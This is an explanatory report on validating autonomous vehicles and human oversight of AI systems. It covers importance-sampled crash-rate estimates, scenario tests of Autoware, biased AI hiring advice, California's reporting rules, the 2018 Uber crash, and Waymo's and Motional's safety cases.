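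Suppose a very dangerous cut-in happens once in every million encounters with other cars, and the engineers make it happen once in every hundred. Each result from such a cut-in then has a weight of:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 100) = 1/10,000

If the car crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins, 50,000 simulated encounters will include about 500 of them and 100 crashes. After weighting, those 100 crashes count as 0.01 of a crash in 50,000 encounters, which is the true rate of 0.2 per million. Without importance sampling, the engineers would need 500 million encounters to see 100 crashes.

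The estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of the dangerous situation. If engineers assume that a dangerous cut-in happens once in a million encounters but it really happens five times, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, however many tests they run. If the simulator never produces a situation that causes crashes in real life, weighting the results can't account for those crashes.

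Long drives add another difficulty, because the simulated drivers make many choices and their weights are multiplied together. If the test makes each of 100 choices 10% more likely than in real traffic, the final weight is about 1/14,000, and if it makes each one 10% less likely, the weight is about 38,000. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate. To prevent this, engineers leave nearly all the traffic unchanged and alter only one car's behaviour at critical moments.

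### Teaching traffic when to be dangerous

Choosing those moments is difficult. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to do it. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns from rewards. The ordinary method failed because almost every moment of driving is safe and teaches the network nothing about crashes. The team therefore removed the safe moments from the training data, which in one experiment were 99.3% of the time steps, and joined up the critical ones. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

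For the safety test, the researchers rewarded the network for making the estimated crash rate precise, not for causing as many crashes as possible. They checked the method on a simulated two-lane motorway. To measure the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, a tester needs about (1.645 ÷ 0.3)² = 30 crashes. That took 190 million drives of 400 metres each in ordinary simulated traffic, but about 91,000 with the trained traffic, or roughly 2,100 times fewer.

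The trained traffic caused a crash in about one drive in 300, compared with one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types. Because the team ran 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic for comparison, this is strong evidence that the faster test matches the slower simulation. It doesn't show that either matches a real road.

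Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks. They surrounded it with simulated cars, which it braked and swerved to avoid. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

### The October 2026 assessment

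Some of the same researchers have since built a two-part test that an outside body could run without access to a company's code. Liu and colleagues compare the first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, to a human driving test. It tests 14 skills in 783 concrete scenarios. The car attempts each scenario three times and fails a skill if it collides even once.

Liu and colleagues ran it in simulation on a newer version of Autoware, which passed six of the 14:

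| Skill | Scenarios | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crossing | 50 | 0% |
| Pass a stopped car that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
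| Respond to a car turning right | 72 | 2.8% |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Respond to a car entering a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% |
| Respond to a car turning left | 99 | 55.6% |
| Respond to an oncoming car crossing into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 78.8% |

The test also measures caution. Autoware never hit a car that cut in, but it overreacted in 81% of the cut-in runs, which put it at risk of being hit from behind. Reporting only a "pass" would omit that risk.

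The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town modelled on the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, among traffic that changed on every lap. Its estimated rate was one crash every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of one every 333,000 miles or so, which comes from Michigan crash records.

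This is weak evidence about commercial driverless taxis, since Autoware is mainly a research tool. Autoware is also an easy case for the method because it crashes so often. At one crash in 332 miles, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would be enough to produce 30 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 10 million miles to produce as many, so importance sampling would be more useful for testing that car. The October results don't yet show that the test can measure such a car's crash rate accurately.

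The second part did find faults the team had not planned for. In one, a car edged into a small roundabout and Autoware changed path to avoid it, then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed this after the team reported it. In another, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a car that was facing a red light, because Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic lights.

The roundabout fault also weakens the first part of the test. Liu and colleagues say that a car which passes all the scenarios for a skill has that skill with 95% confidence. They calculate this by assuming that a car which passes one scenario will probably pass others with similar speeds and distances. But the roundabout fault appeared only when the two cars were in a very specific position. A car could pass the scenarios on either side of such a position and still fail at it.

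On the real track, a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten tests, five with a car turning left in front of it and five with a child stepping into the road. If those had been random samples of such dangers, ten passes would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 26%. The software is also old. Liu and colleagues had already described field tests at Mcity in an earlier report on the assessment in May 2025. At that time, they called the first part of the assessment the Driver Licensing Test.

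### Gaps in the list of scenarios

No list can contain every concrete scenario, because engineers can always choose a parameter value between two others. Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that they had no method for deciding when a set of tests covered enough. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, report that engineers still mostly check coverage one factor at a time, or in combinations of two or three.

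Ten factors with five possible values each, such as the weather, the road type and the other car's speed, make about 9.8 million combinations, too many to test in practice. But there are only 1,125 pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. Those tests could easily miss a crash that happens only when it is dark and wet, a lorry blocks the view and a cyclist is turning.

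Mühlenstädt and Bause propose comparing whole traffic scenes instead. They turn each scene into a graph whose points are road users and whose links show who is following, beside or facing whom. A program can then search recordings of real traffic for scenes unlike any in the test set. This can reveal arrangements of traffic that the tests miss, but only if they appear in the recordings.

Even a sensible list of skills can omit a lot. The 14 in the October assessment match crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes in the county around Mcity in 2021. Only one of them, handling a traffic light, tests whether the car obeys traffic law. A list based on collisions can also miss dangerous behaviour that rarely causes a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus.

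Engineers increasingly use AI to look for scenarios they have missed. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes unusual scenarios and another criticises them. A simulator runs the improved versions, and the system then either varies those that caused trouble or tries something new. It works on a laptop, and the researchers report that it found more hazards than simpler methods. However, the experiments used layouts of obstacles rather than road traffic.

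AI-generated crashes can mislead testers if the tested car had no way to avoid them. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated road users to cause crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. In city traffic, Regulation 157's fuzzy driver model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes these road users caused, about twice the share for the best rival method. Most crashes in a raw count from that rival method would therefore be ones that the fuzzy driver model couldn't have avoided either.

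At roundabouts the share fell to 57.5%. The fuzzy driver model can only brake, which is often not enough when cars approach from the side. Olleja's team found that the model brakes much earlier than real people, so an attentive human might not have avoided some of the crashes that Xiao and colleagues call avoidable.

### Simulated sensors and road users

A simulator can also get the physics wrong. If it overestimates the road's grip, it could pass a car that would crash in the rain. Liu and colleagues limit braking to 7.1 m/s², which assumes a dry road. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car braking that hard needs a gap of about 7 metres to avoid a collision. If a wet road allows only 3.9 m/s², the car needs about 13 metres.

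Sensor data is harder to simulate than tyre behaviour. In the October assessment, the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every other road user, both in software and on the track. The crashes therefore came from bad decisions rather than from failures to detect something, and the true crash rate could be even higher. Engineers can add artificial camera images or, as the Mcity system can, paste virtual cars into real camera images, but the software may recognise a pasted car more easily than a real one in low sun.

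The natural way to check a simulator is to run the same concrete scenario there and on the track, then compare when the car brakes and how much room it leaves. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, if the car brakes 0.3 seconds later on the track, the simulator's result is off by 3 metres. Liu and colleagues found similar kinds of crash in both settings but do not report how closely the results agreed.

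Human behaviour is also hard to simulate. In the cut-in tests, the other car keeps its speed whatever the test car does, which makes the test repeatable but unlike much real driving. For longer drives, engineers use traffic models that learn from recordings of human drivers. Liu and colleagues also made each simulated driver sometimes fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjusted these errors until the types of crash matched real records. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality.

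The match is close, but the team tuned the model to produce it. The match is weaker evidence about things the team did not tune, such as how people behave around a driverless car. Some drivers may push in front of one because they expect it to give way, and recordings of ordinary traffic can't show how often this happens.

Estimated crash rates can vary enormously with the set-up. The 2023 figures for Autoware at Mcity imply about one crash in 700,000 tests in ordinary traffic, while the 2026 estimate is one crash in 332 miles. The length of a test can't explain a difference that large. The newer software may be worse, or the newer traffic may be more dangerous, and the published results don't separate these two effects. An estimated crash rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what traffic was simulated.

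The same caution applies to large totals of simulated miles. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* cites tens of billions, far more than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for road deaths. Their calculation would apply to simulated miles only if the simulator produced every kind of fatal danger as often as the road does.

### When the software changes

Scenario tests are more useful than road miles when a company updates its software, because the company can rerun every simulated scenario on the new version and see which results changed. With road miles, it has to argue about how many of the old miles still count. A test developed with one driving program also often works well on another. Feng and colleagues used their trained traffic on a second driving model without retraining the traffic, and still measured the crash rate accurately about 1,000 times faster than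 in ordinary traffic. When Xiao's team replaced the driving software with a quite different one, the share of avoidable crashes fell only from 88.7% to 86.0%.

Test results from before a software update do not carry over to the updated car. A change that makes the car brake earlier for pedestrians, for example, might also make it brake for shadows. Developers who see the same scenarios after every update may fix those cases without making the car safer in general. Random traffic on every lap makes it harder to tailor the car to the test, and testers can also keep some scenarios secret.

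Track tests are too slow to repeat in full, so a company usually has to choose which ones to run again. The choice should depend on what changed. If an update affects how the car interprets camera images, rerunning thousands of simulations that bypass the cameras will not show whether the car still detects a child at dusk.

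## Tests in which people work alongside the AI

Bias audits and scenario tests usually examine software without the people who work with it. Most employers, however, use hiring tools to advise a recruiter, who makes the final choice, so an audit can miss what recruiters do with the advice. Companies test driverless cars on public roads, by contrast, with a safety driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary, and later run them with nobody in the driver's seat. If the safety driver prevents crashes during a trial, the results can make the software look safer than it is.

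### When the advice is biased

The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Review protects applicants only if reviewers notice and correct biased advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this, using 1,526 decisions by 528 online participants in the US.

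Each participant saw a job description and five men's résumés. Four of the men were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth was not. Names and membership of student and cultural groups indicated race. Other people had already rated the qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, and they did this four times. They had no advice in the first round. In the other three, a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models, and also tested it in reverse.

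They discarded any selection that included the unqualified candidate, so every remaining selection had two White candidates and one other, or the opposite. These are the estimates for the eight high-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants chose two White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | no advice | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
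| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only slightly. If 75% of selections include two White candidates, White candidates are selected 87.5% of the time and the others 62.5%. The impact ratio, which is the second rate divided by the first, is 0.71 and fails the four-fifths rule. Without the AI's advice, the same people treated the groups almost equally. The results for eight low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper, were broadly similar, but more of the differences could have been due to chance.

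Distrusting the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Even when participants rated its recommendations as poor, severe bias against White candidates made them 44.6% less likely to choose two White candidates for high-paid jobs. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

According to the university's summary, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. Wilson and colleagues' own analysis is less encouraging. For high-paid jobs, the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates rose by about 13%, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. In the experiments with Asian candidates, the main change was that participants preferred them less for low-paid jobs. Using the association test to reduce bias needs another trial before an employer relies on it.

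Writing for Brookings, the researchers argue that policies requiring a "human in the loop" are not enough to deal with this problem. Their experiment supports this claim for quick choices between equally good candidates, where the AI's advice can break the tie. It is weaker evidence about professional recruiters, who answer to an employer if they recommend someone unsuitable.

### Recruiters who could look beyond the list

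*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has started them off with 100 recommended candidates, whom they can consider or ignore. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

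Its fairness measure, the conditional demographic parity ratio, works like an impact ratio but always divides women's selection rate by men's, so it can exceed 1. The researchers calculated both rates from the CVs available each month. Despite the word "conditional", the main figures are not adjusted for qualifications. A month with many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men, could lower the ratio even if every recruiter chose fairly.

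| Who chose the candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its highest-ranked candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the AI's list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

To measure the AI alone, the researchers took as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted. In the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.710 for those names and 0.854 for the recruiters' final choices. Human oversight therefore closed about half the gap, but recruiters still contacted women at a rate about 15% below men's. The ratio also varied widely between occupations. It was 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 for senior executives, and contacts favoured men in 85% of the 87 job categories.

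It is less certain that recruiters did better with the AI than without it. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult a job seemed or its industry, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. Kaya and Bogers also report a difference of 0.063 in their text, but their averages of 0.813 and 0.854 differ by only 0.041.

### Why the two results differ

The Jobindex and Washington results are more similar than the studies' headlines suggest. When Jobindex recruiters chose from the AI's list, their ratio of 0.791 fell between the AI's own ratio and that of recruiters who ignored the AI. When the AI was severely biased, the Washington participants' choices also fell between its advice and what people chose without it. The Jobindex recruiters ended up with a fairer result than either the AI or the recruiters who ignored it because they then searched for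 more candidates themselves, which the Washington participants could not do.

Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, whereas the Washington résumés made race fairly obvious. A Jobindex recruiter could still pick up hints of gender from someone's work history, but could not easily copy a preference for men from the AI. Another difference is that people in the Washington experiment showed almost no racial preference without advice, so biased advice could only make their choices less equal. At Jobindex, the AI was less balanced than the recruiters, so they had an imbalance to correct.

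When an employer's recruiters see only the tool's shortlist, with names attached, their situation is closer to the Washington experiment. Letting them search the rejected applications would bring it closer to Jobindex, but would take time the tool was supposed to save.

Recruiters may also misjudge how much control they have. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters generally believed they had the final say, but they used AI to define a job's requirements, write the scoring guide for interviews and summarise what candidates said. Each of these uses can affect who looks qualified before anyone makes a decision, and an audit of the final ranking would not detect that effect. Many recruiters felt they had to use AI because managers pressured them or applicants were using it. The recruiters reported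 only small gains in efficiency, and Surati and colleagues saw a risk that recruiters, especially junior ones, would lose the skills needed to check the AI's work.

Interviews cannot measure how often AI changed a decision, and 22 volunteers may not be typical. An employer could measure the effect by giving its recruiters matched applications and randomly showing or hiding the tool's advice. It would need about 58 independent decisions with advice and 58 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one in Washington, from 50% to 75%. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 of each. A small trial can therefore detect strong influence, but an employer would need a much larger one to tell whether the small gaps that researchers find in models tested alone affect people's decisions.

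People can do a worse job of checking an AI's work when the AI is better. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using high-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel", which safety drivers can literally do.

### What a supervised road trial records

Under California Department of Motor Vehicles rules, a safety driver must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. The car's sensors and software record what happened before each takeover. Engineers can also search the recordings for near misses, such as when the car braked very hard or came very close to someone without hitting them.

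A safety driver may take over when no crash was about to happen, so engineers can simulate the next few seconds with the software still in control. Suppose the driver brakes when the car is 15 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second. If the software would have started braking half a second later, the car would have had 10 metres left and needed to brake at 5 m/s². That is possible on a dry road, so the driver was being cautious. If the software had not detected the cyclist at all, the simulation would end in a crash.

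The simulation still relies on a guess about how other people would have behaved, because the recording shows how the cyclist moved near a car that braked, not near one that kept going. The company usually runs the simulation itself, and a small change in the assumed behaviour can turn a crash into a near miss.

The crash rate in a supervised trial depends on the driver as well as the software:

crash rate = rate of dangerous software errors × share of errors the driver fails to correct

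If the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the safety driver corrects 99% of these errors, there will be one crash per million miles. If a less attentive driver corrects only 90%, there will be one per 100,000 miles. With nobody to correct the errors, there will be one every 10,000 miles. A good crash record with a safety driver is therefore weak evidence about how safe the car is without one, unless the company also counts and analyses the times the driver took over.

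### Why disengagement counts cannot rank companies

For years, California published counts of disengagements. A disengagement occurred when the automated system switched off because it had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take control, as the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains. The annual reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), so the company with the most miles per disengagement is not necessarily the safest.

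Suppose two companies use identical software. One tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while the other tests on quiet roads and tells its drivers to wait. The first could easily report ten times as many disengagements per mile, although its cars are no worse and its trial may be safer. Publishing a ranking based on these counts would also reward companies for letting drivers intervene later.

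The reports also left out a lot of driving, because companies did not have to include simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, or cars in commercial service. Of the roughly 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half had no driver aboard. A low count on those miles means something different, because nobody was in the car to take over as a precaution.

New rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and dropped disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead:

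| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| System failures that made a person take over | Monthly | No | Quarterly, mainly for Level 3 |
| Cars stuck in a traffic lane | No | Monthly | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |

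Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Companies must also pass on notices that police officers issue when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law.

Hard braking is now defined as slowing by more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking by this definition is much easier to compare than a driver's decision to take over. But the definition leaves out slower streets, including many where people walk and cycle, and a company's cars will probably still brake hard more often if it tests them in heavier traffic.

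The new reports may also omit some of the most useful takeovers. A system failure means a malfunction that stops the software from driving reliably, and the braking rule covers only braking while the car is in autonomous mode. If the software is running normally but misjudges a pedestrian, and the safety driver switches it off and brakes, the event might not appear in either report. Companies should still record and simulate such cases, even if they do not have to report them to the state.

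According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state now also requires makers of cars and other light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before they test without one. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an average driver has a 91% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash. A driver who crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance. The requirement gives a company time to find common faults, but 50,000 miles is too short a distance to show much about how often a vehicle crashes, especially since the safety driver prevents some crashes.

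### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

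| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system first detected the pedestrian, but classified her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, too late for it to avoid one |
| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver began to steer left |

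The system also classified the woman as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. The car was travelling at about 45 mph when it detected her and 39 mph when it hit her, roughly 100 metres later. If the software had recognised the danger at once, the car could have stopped in time by braking at about 2 m/s², much more gently than in an emergency stop.

Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, even to reduce the impact, and relied on the safety driver instead. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. This left the safety driver as the last protection against an error that the engineers knew their software could make.

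The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber had not done enough about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier put two people in each test car, then removed the second. A camera filmed the remaining driver, but the company rarely checked the recordings. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

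Before the crash, Uber could have tested how long drivers kept their eyes on the road, how quickly they responded to staged faults on a test track, and whether both got worse over a long shift. Afterwards it brought back the second person, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems available during tests. Such measures matter more as the software improves, because a driver who has not had to intervene for weeks has less reason to expect the next error.

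### Taking the monitor out

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, launched publicly in mid-2025 with a monitor in the front of each car to supervise, and the first public rides without one began in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, said the company would mix a few unsupervised cars into the monitored fleet and increase their share over time, InsideEVs reported.

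Electrek counted at least eight robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported to the federal regulator by then, and noted that the monitor usually sat in the passenger seat. A monitor there is less able to steer or brake than a safety driver behind the wheel. The eight crashes therefore happened under an arrangement that differs from both an ordinary supervised trial and a car with nobody aboard.

Tesla announced in July that its unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The claim depends on what counts as notable, but even if it meant no crash of the kind people report to the police, an average human driver would have about a 49% chance of driving that far without one. By late August, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without onboard monitors (Bonk,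 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September, Tesla said its unsupervised cars had driven more than a million miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

A gradual change like Tesla's exposes fewer people to any serious fault that monitors had been correcting, because only a few cars run unsupervised at first. It also lets the company compare how often monitored and unsupervised cars brake hard or get stuck on the same streets. The comparison is fair only if both kinds get similar routes, hours and weather. If the unsupervised cars get the easiest trips, they can look as safe as the monitored ones when they are not.

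A driverless car may still rely on remote staff. California's new rules set training and licensing standards for these workers, who may give guidance to a stuck car or, in some cases, drive it remotely. A company that tests with a safety driver may never learn how well its remote staff handle problems, because the safety driver can deal with them first. The company can test remote staff before launch by staging blocked roads and lost connections, with several cars needing help at once.

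## Safety cases and official checks before a driverless launch

By the time a company removes the safety driver from its cars, it has results from simulators, test tracks and supervised road miles. None of these alone can show that the cars are safe enough. Waymo, Motional, GM and other developers combine them in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case must include an argument for why the results are sufficient, unlike a file of results or a checklist of good practice. Whether anyone outside the company must accept that argument before launch depends on the country.

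### One branch of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. "The car is safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* uses the term "assumption" for a claim that a company asserts without justification.

The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It lists the topics and hazards that a safety case should cover and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, and no federal law requires companies to follow it.

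Waymo set out its general approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). Two years later, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published the criteria that the company uses to decide whether new software is ready. One of them concerns conflicts that other road users start. A branch built on it might look like this:

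| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The car poses no unreasonable risk in the places and conditions where it will operate |
| Narrower claim | When another road user creates a conflict, the car does at least as well as NIEON, Waymo's model of a sober, attentive driver |
| Argument | Good scores support the claim if the scenarios resemble real conflicts, the simulator behaves like the real car, and NIEON is a suitable standard |
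| Evidence | Scores for each group of scenarios, and track tests that check the simulator |
| Doubt | The real car may start braking later than the simulated one |

Waymo's method counts a scenario in the car's favour if the car does better than the reference driver, and against it if the car does worse. Suppose a group has 200 cut-ins. The car does better in 30, worse in 10 and equally well in 160, so its net score is (30 − 10) ÷ 200, or +10%. If the minimum for this group is +5%, the car passes.

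Suppose track tests show that the real car brakes 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one. Engineers add the delay to the simulation and run the scenarios again. The car now does better in 15 and worse in 15, so its score falls to zero and it fails. The company can fix the delay or limit the car to slower roads, where the delay matters less. It could also accept the risk, but somebody would have to sign for that decision.

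Even if the argument has no known fault, doubts about its assumptions add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the three assumptions, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 86%.

A safety case can deal only with doubts that somebody has raised. Waymo therefore has its safety case written by specialists who did not develop or run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. According to Favarò and colleagues, this separation helps the company find reasons why a claim might be wrong. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues), also from Waymo, describes how to judge the support for each claim from the evidence upwards. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to launch.

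### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo reviews each new combination of software, vehicle and operating area against twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the fixes |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable test |
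| Collision avoidance | Performance against a reference driver in conflicts that others start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
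| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether someone has reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and suspend it if necessary |

Some criteria measure how the car drives, while others measure whether staff have completed the safety work. Neither kind is enough alone. For example, a company could do well on the second kind even if its car drives badly.

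Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result.

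Waymo doesn't combine the remaining risks into a single number. Favarò and colleagues say that this is not currently possible for such different sources of harm, so the board makes a qualitative judgment from all twelve results. No criterion has formal priority over the others, and one poor result is seldom enough to block a release, although single events have done so in the past.

The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at first, or cap the fleet's miles in each city. Suppose Waymo expects between one and three serious crashes per 10 million miles. With a cap of 1 million miles, the expected number is between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 5 to 15 over 50 million miles. The cap limits the total harm while the company checks its prediction, but it doesn't reduce the risk per mile, so a pedestrian who meets one of the cars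 is no safer.

Waymo's paper leaves out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Without the targets, an outsider cannot tell whether the standard is strict, and two companies could adopt all twelve criteria and still disagree about whether the same car is ready to launch.

### Motional's version

Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, describes a similar system in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). The three main claims in its safety case are that the company manages risk responsibly, the vehicle copes with faults, and the software drives at least as well as a competent human. A Safety Review Board of company leaders approves the safety case, makes the final decision on each release and accepts any remaining risk. Employees can raise concerns anonymously or use a "Red Button" process to call for an immediate stop.

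Motional gives less detail than Waymo about how it judges the results. It reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an "at-fault incident". At the human crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used, an average driver would have about 3.8 reported crashes in 2 million miles. If drivers were at fault in half of their crashes, an average driver would still have a 15% chance of causing none over that distance. Motional's total also combines miles from several generations of vehicle, and many of those miles were driven with a safety driver aboard.

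The company puts each major software release through 15 years' worth of simulated driving. If that means driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, it comes to about 3.3 million miles. This helps find faults that a new version has introduced. But even if every simulated mile were as good as a real one, the total would be only about 1% of the 275 million miles needed to support a claim about deaths.

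According to *Building the case for AV safety* (2026), GM has one safety case for supervised testing and another for the final product. A company that reuses evidence from the first case in the second has to show that the evidence still applies when nobody is in the driver's seat.

### What nine practitioners said

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who develop or test automated driving, each at a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. When asked how they decide that they have tested enough, the practitioners described comparing results with requirements set in advance, measuring how many kinds of scenario they had covered, and checking whether the car still behaved as expected as the miles accumulated. None named a single threshold, and one described releasing software in stages, each with its own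 mileage target.

They also relied on engineering experience when the numbers were inconclusive. Two people said that time, equipment and development schedules restrict testing, which can force a team to accept known limitations. Someone reading a safety case may not be able to tell whether a company left out a test for lack of time or because it judged the test unnecessary.

Song and colleagues grouped the practitioners' problems into 13 challenges. Some had partial solutions, such as using road recordings to add missing scenarios, but the practitioners had no general solution for others. One tester described critical failures that appear only occasionally and don't recur under the same conditions, so engineers can neither find the cause nor confirm a fix. Another interviewee pointed out that software can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer, so tests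 of the original version may not apply.

The hardest problem was deciding what "safe enough" means. One practitioner used structured safety arguments but still found the top-level claim difficult to settle, since it may involve ethical and legal judgment as well as engineering. The nine participants, seven of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the industry, and none was based in the US. But Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* reports the same difficulty, acknowledging that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

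### Checking the argument

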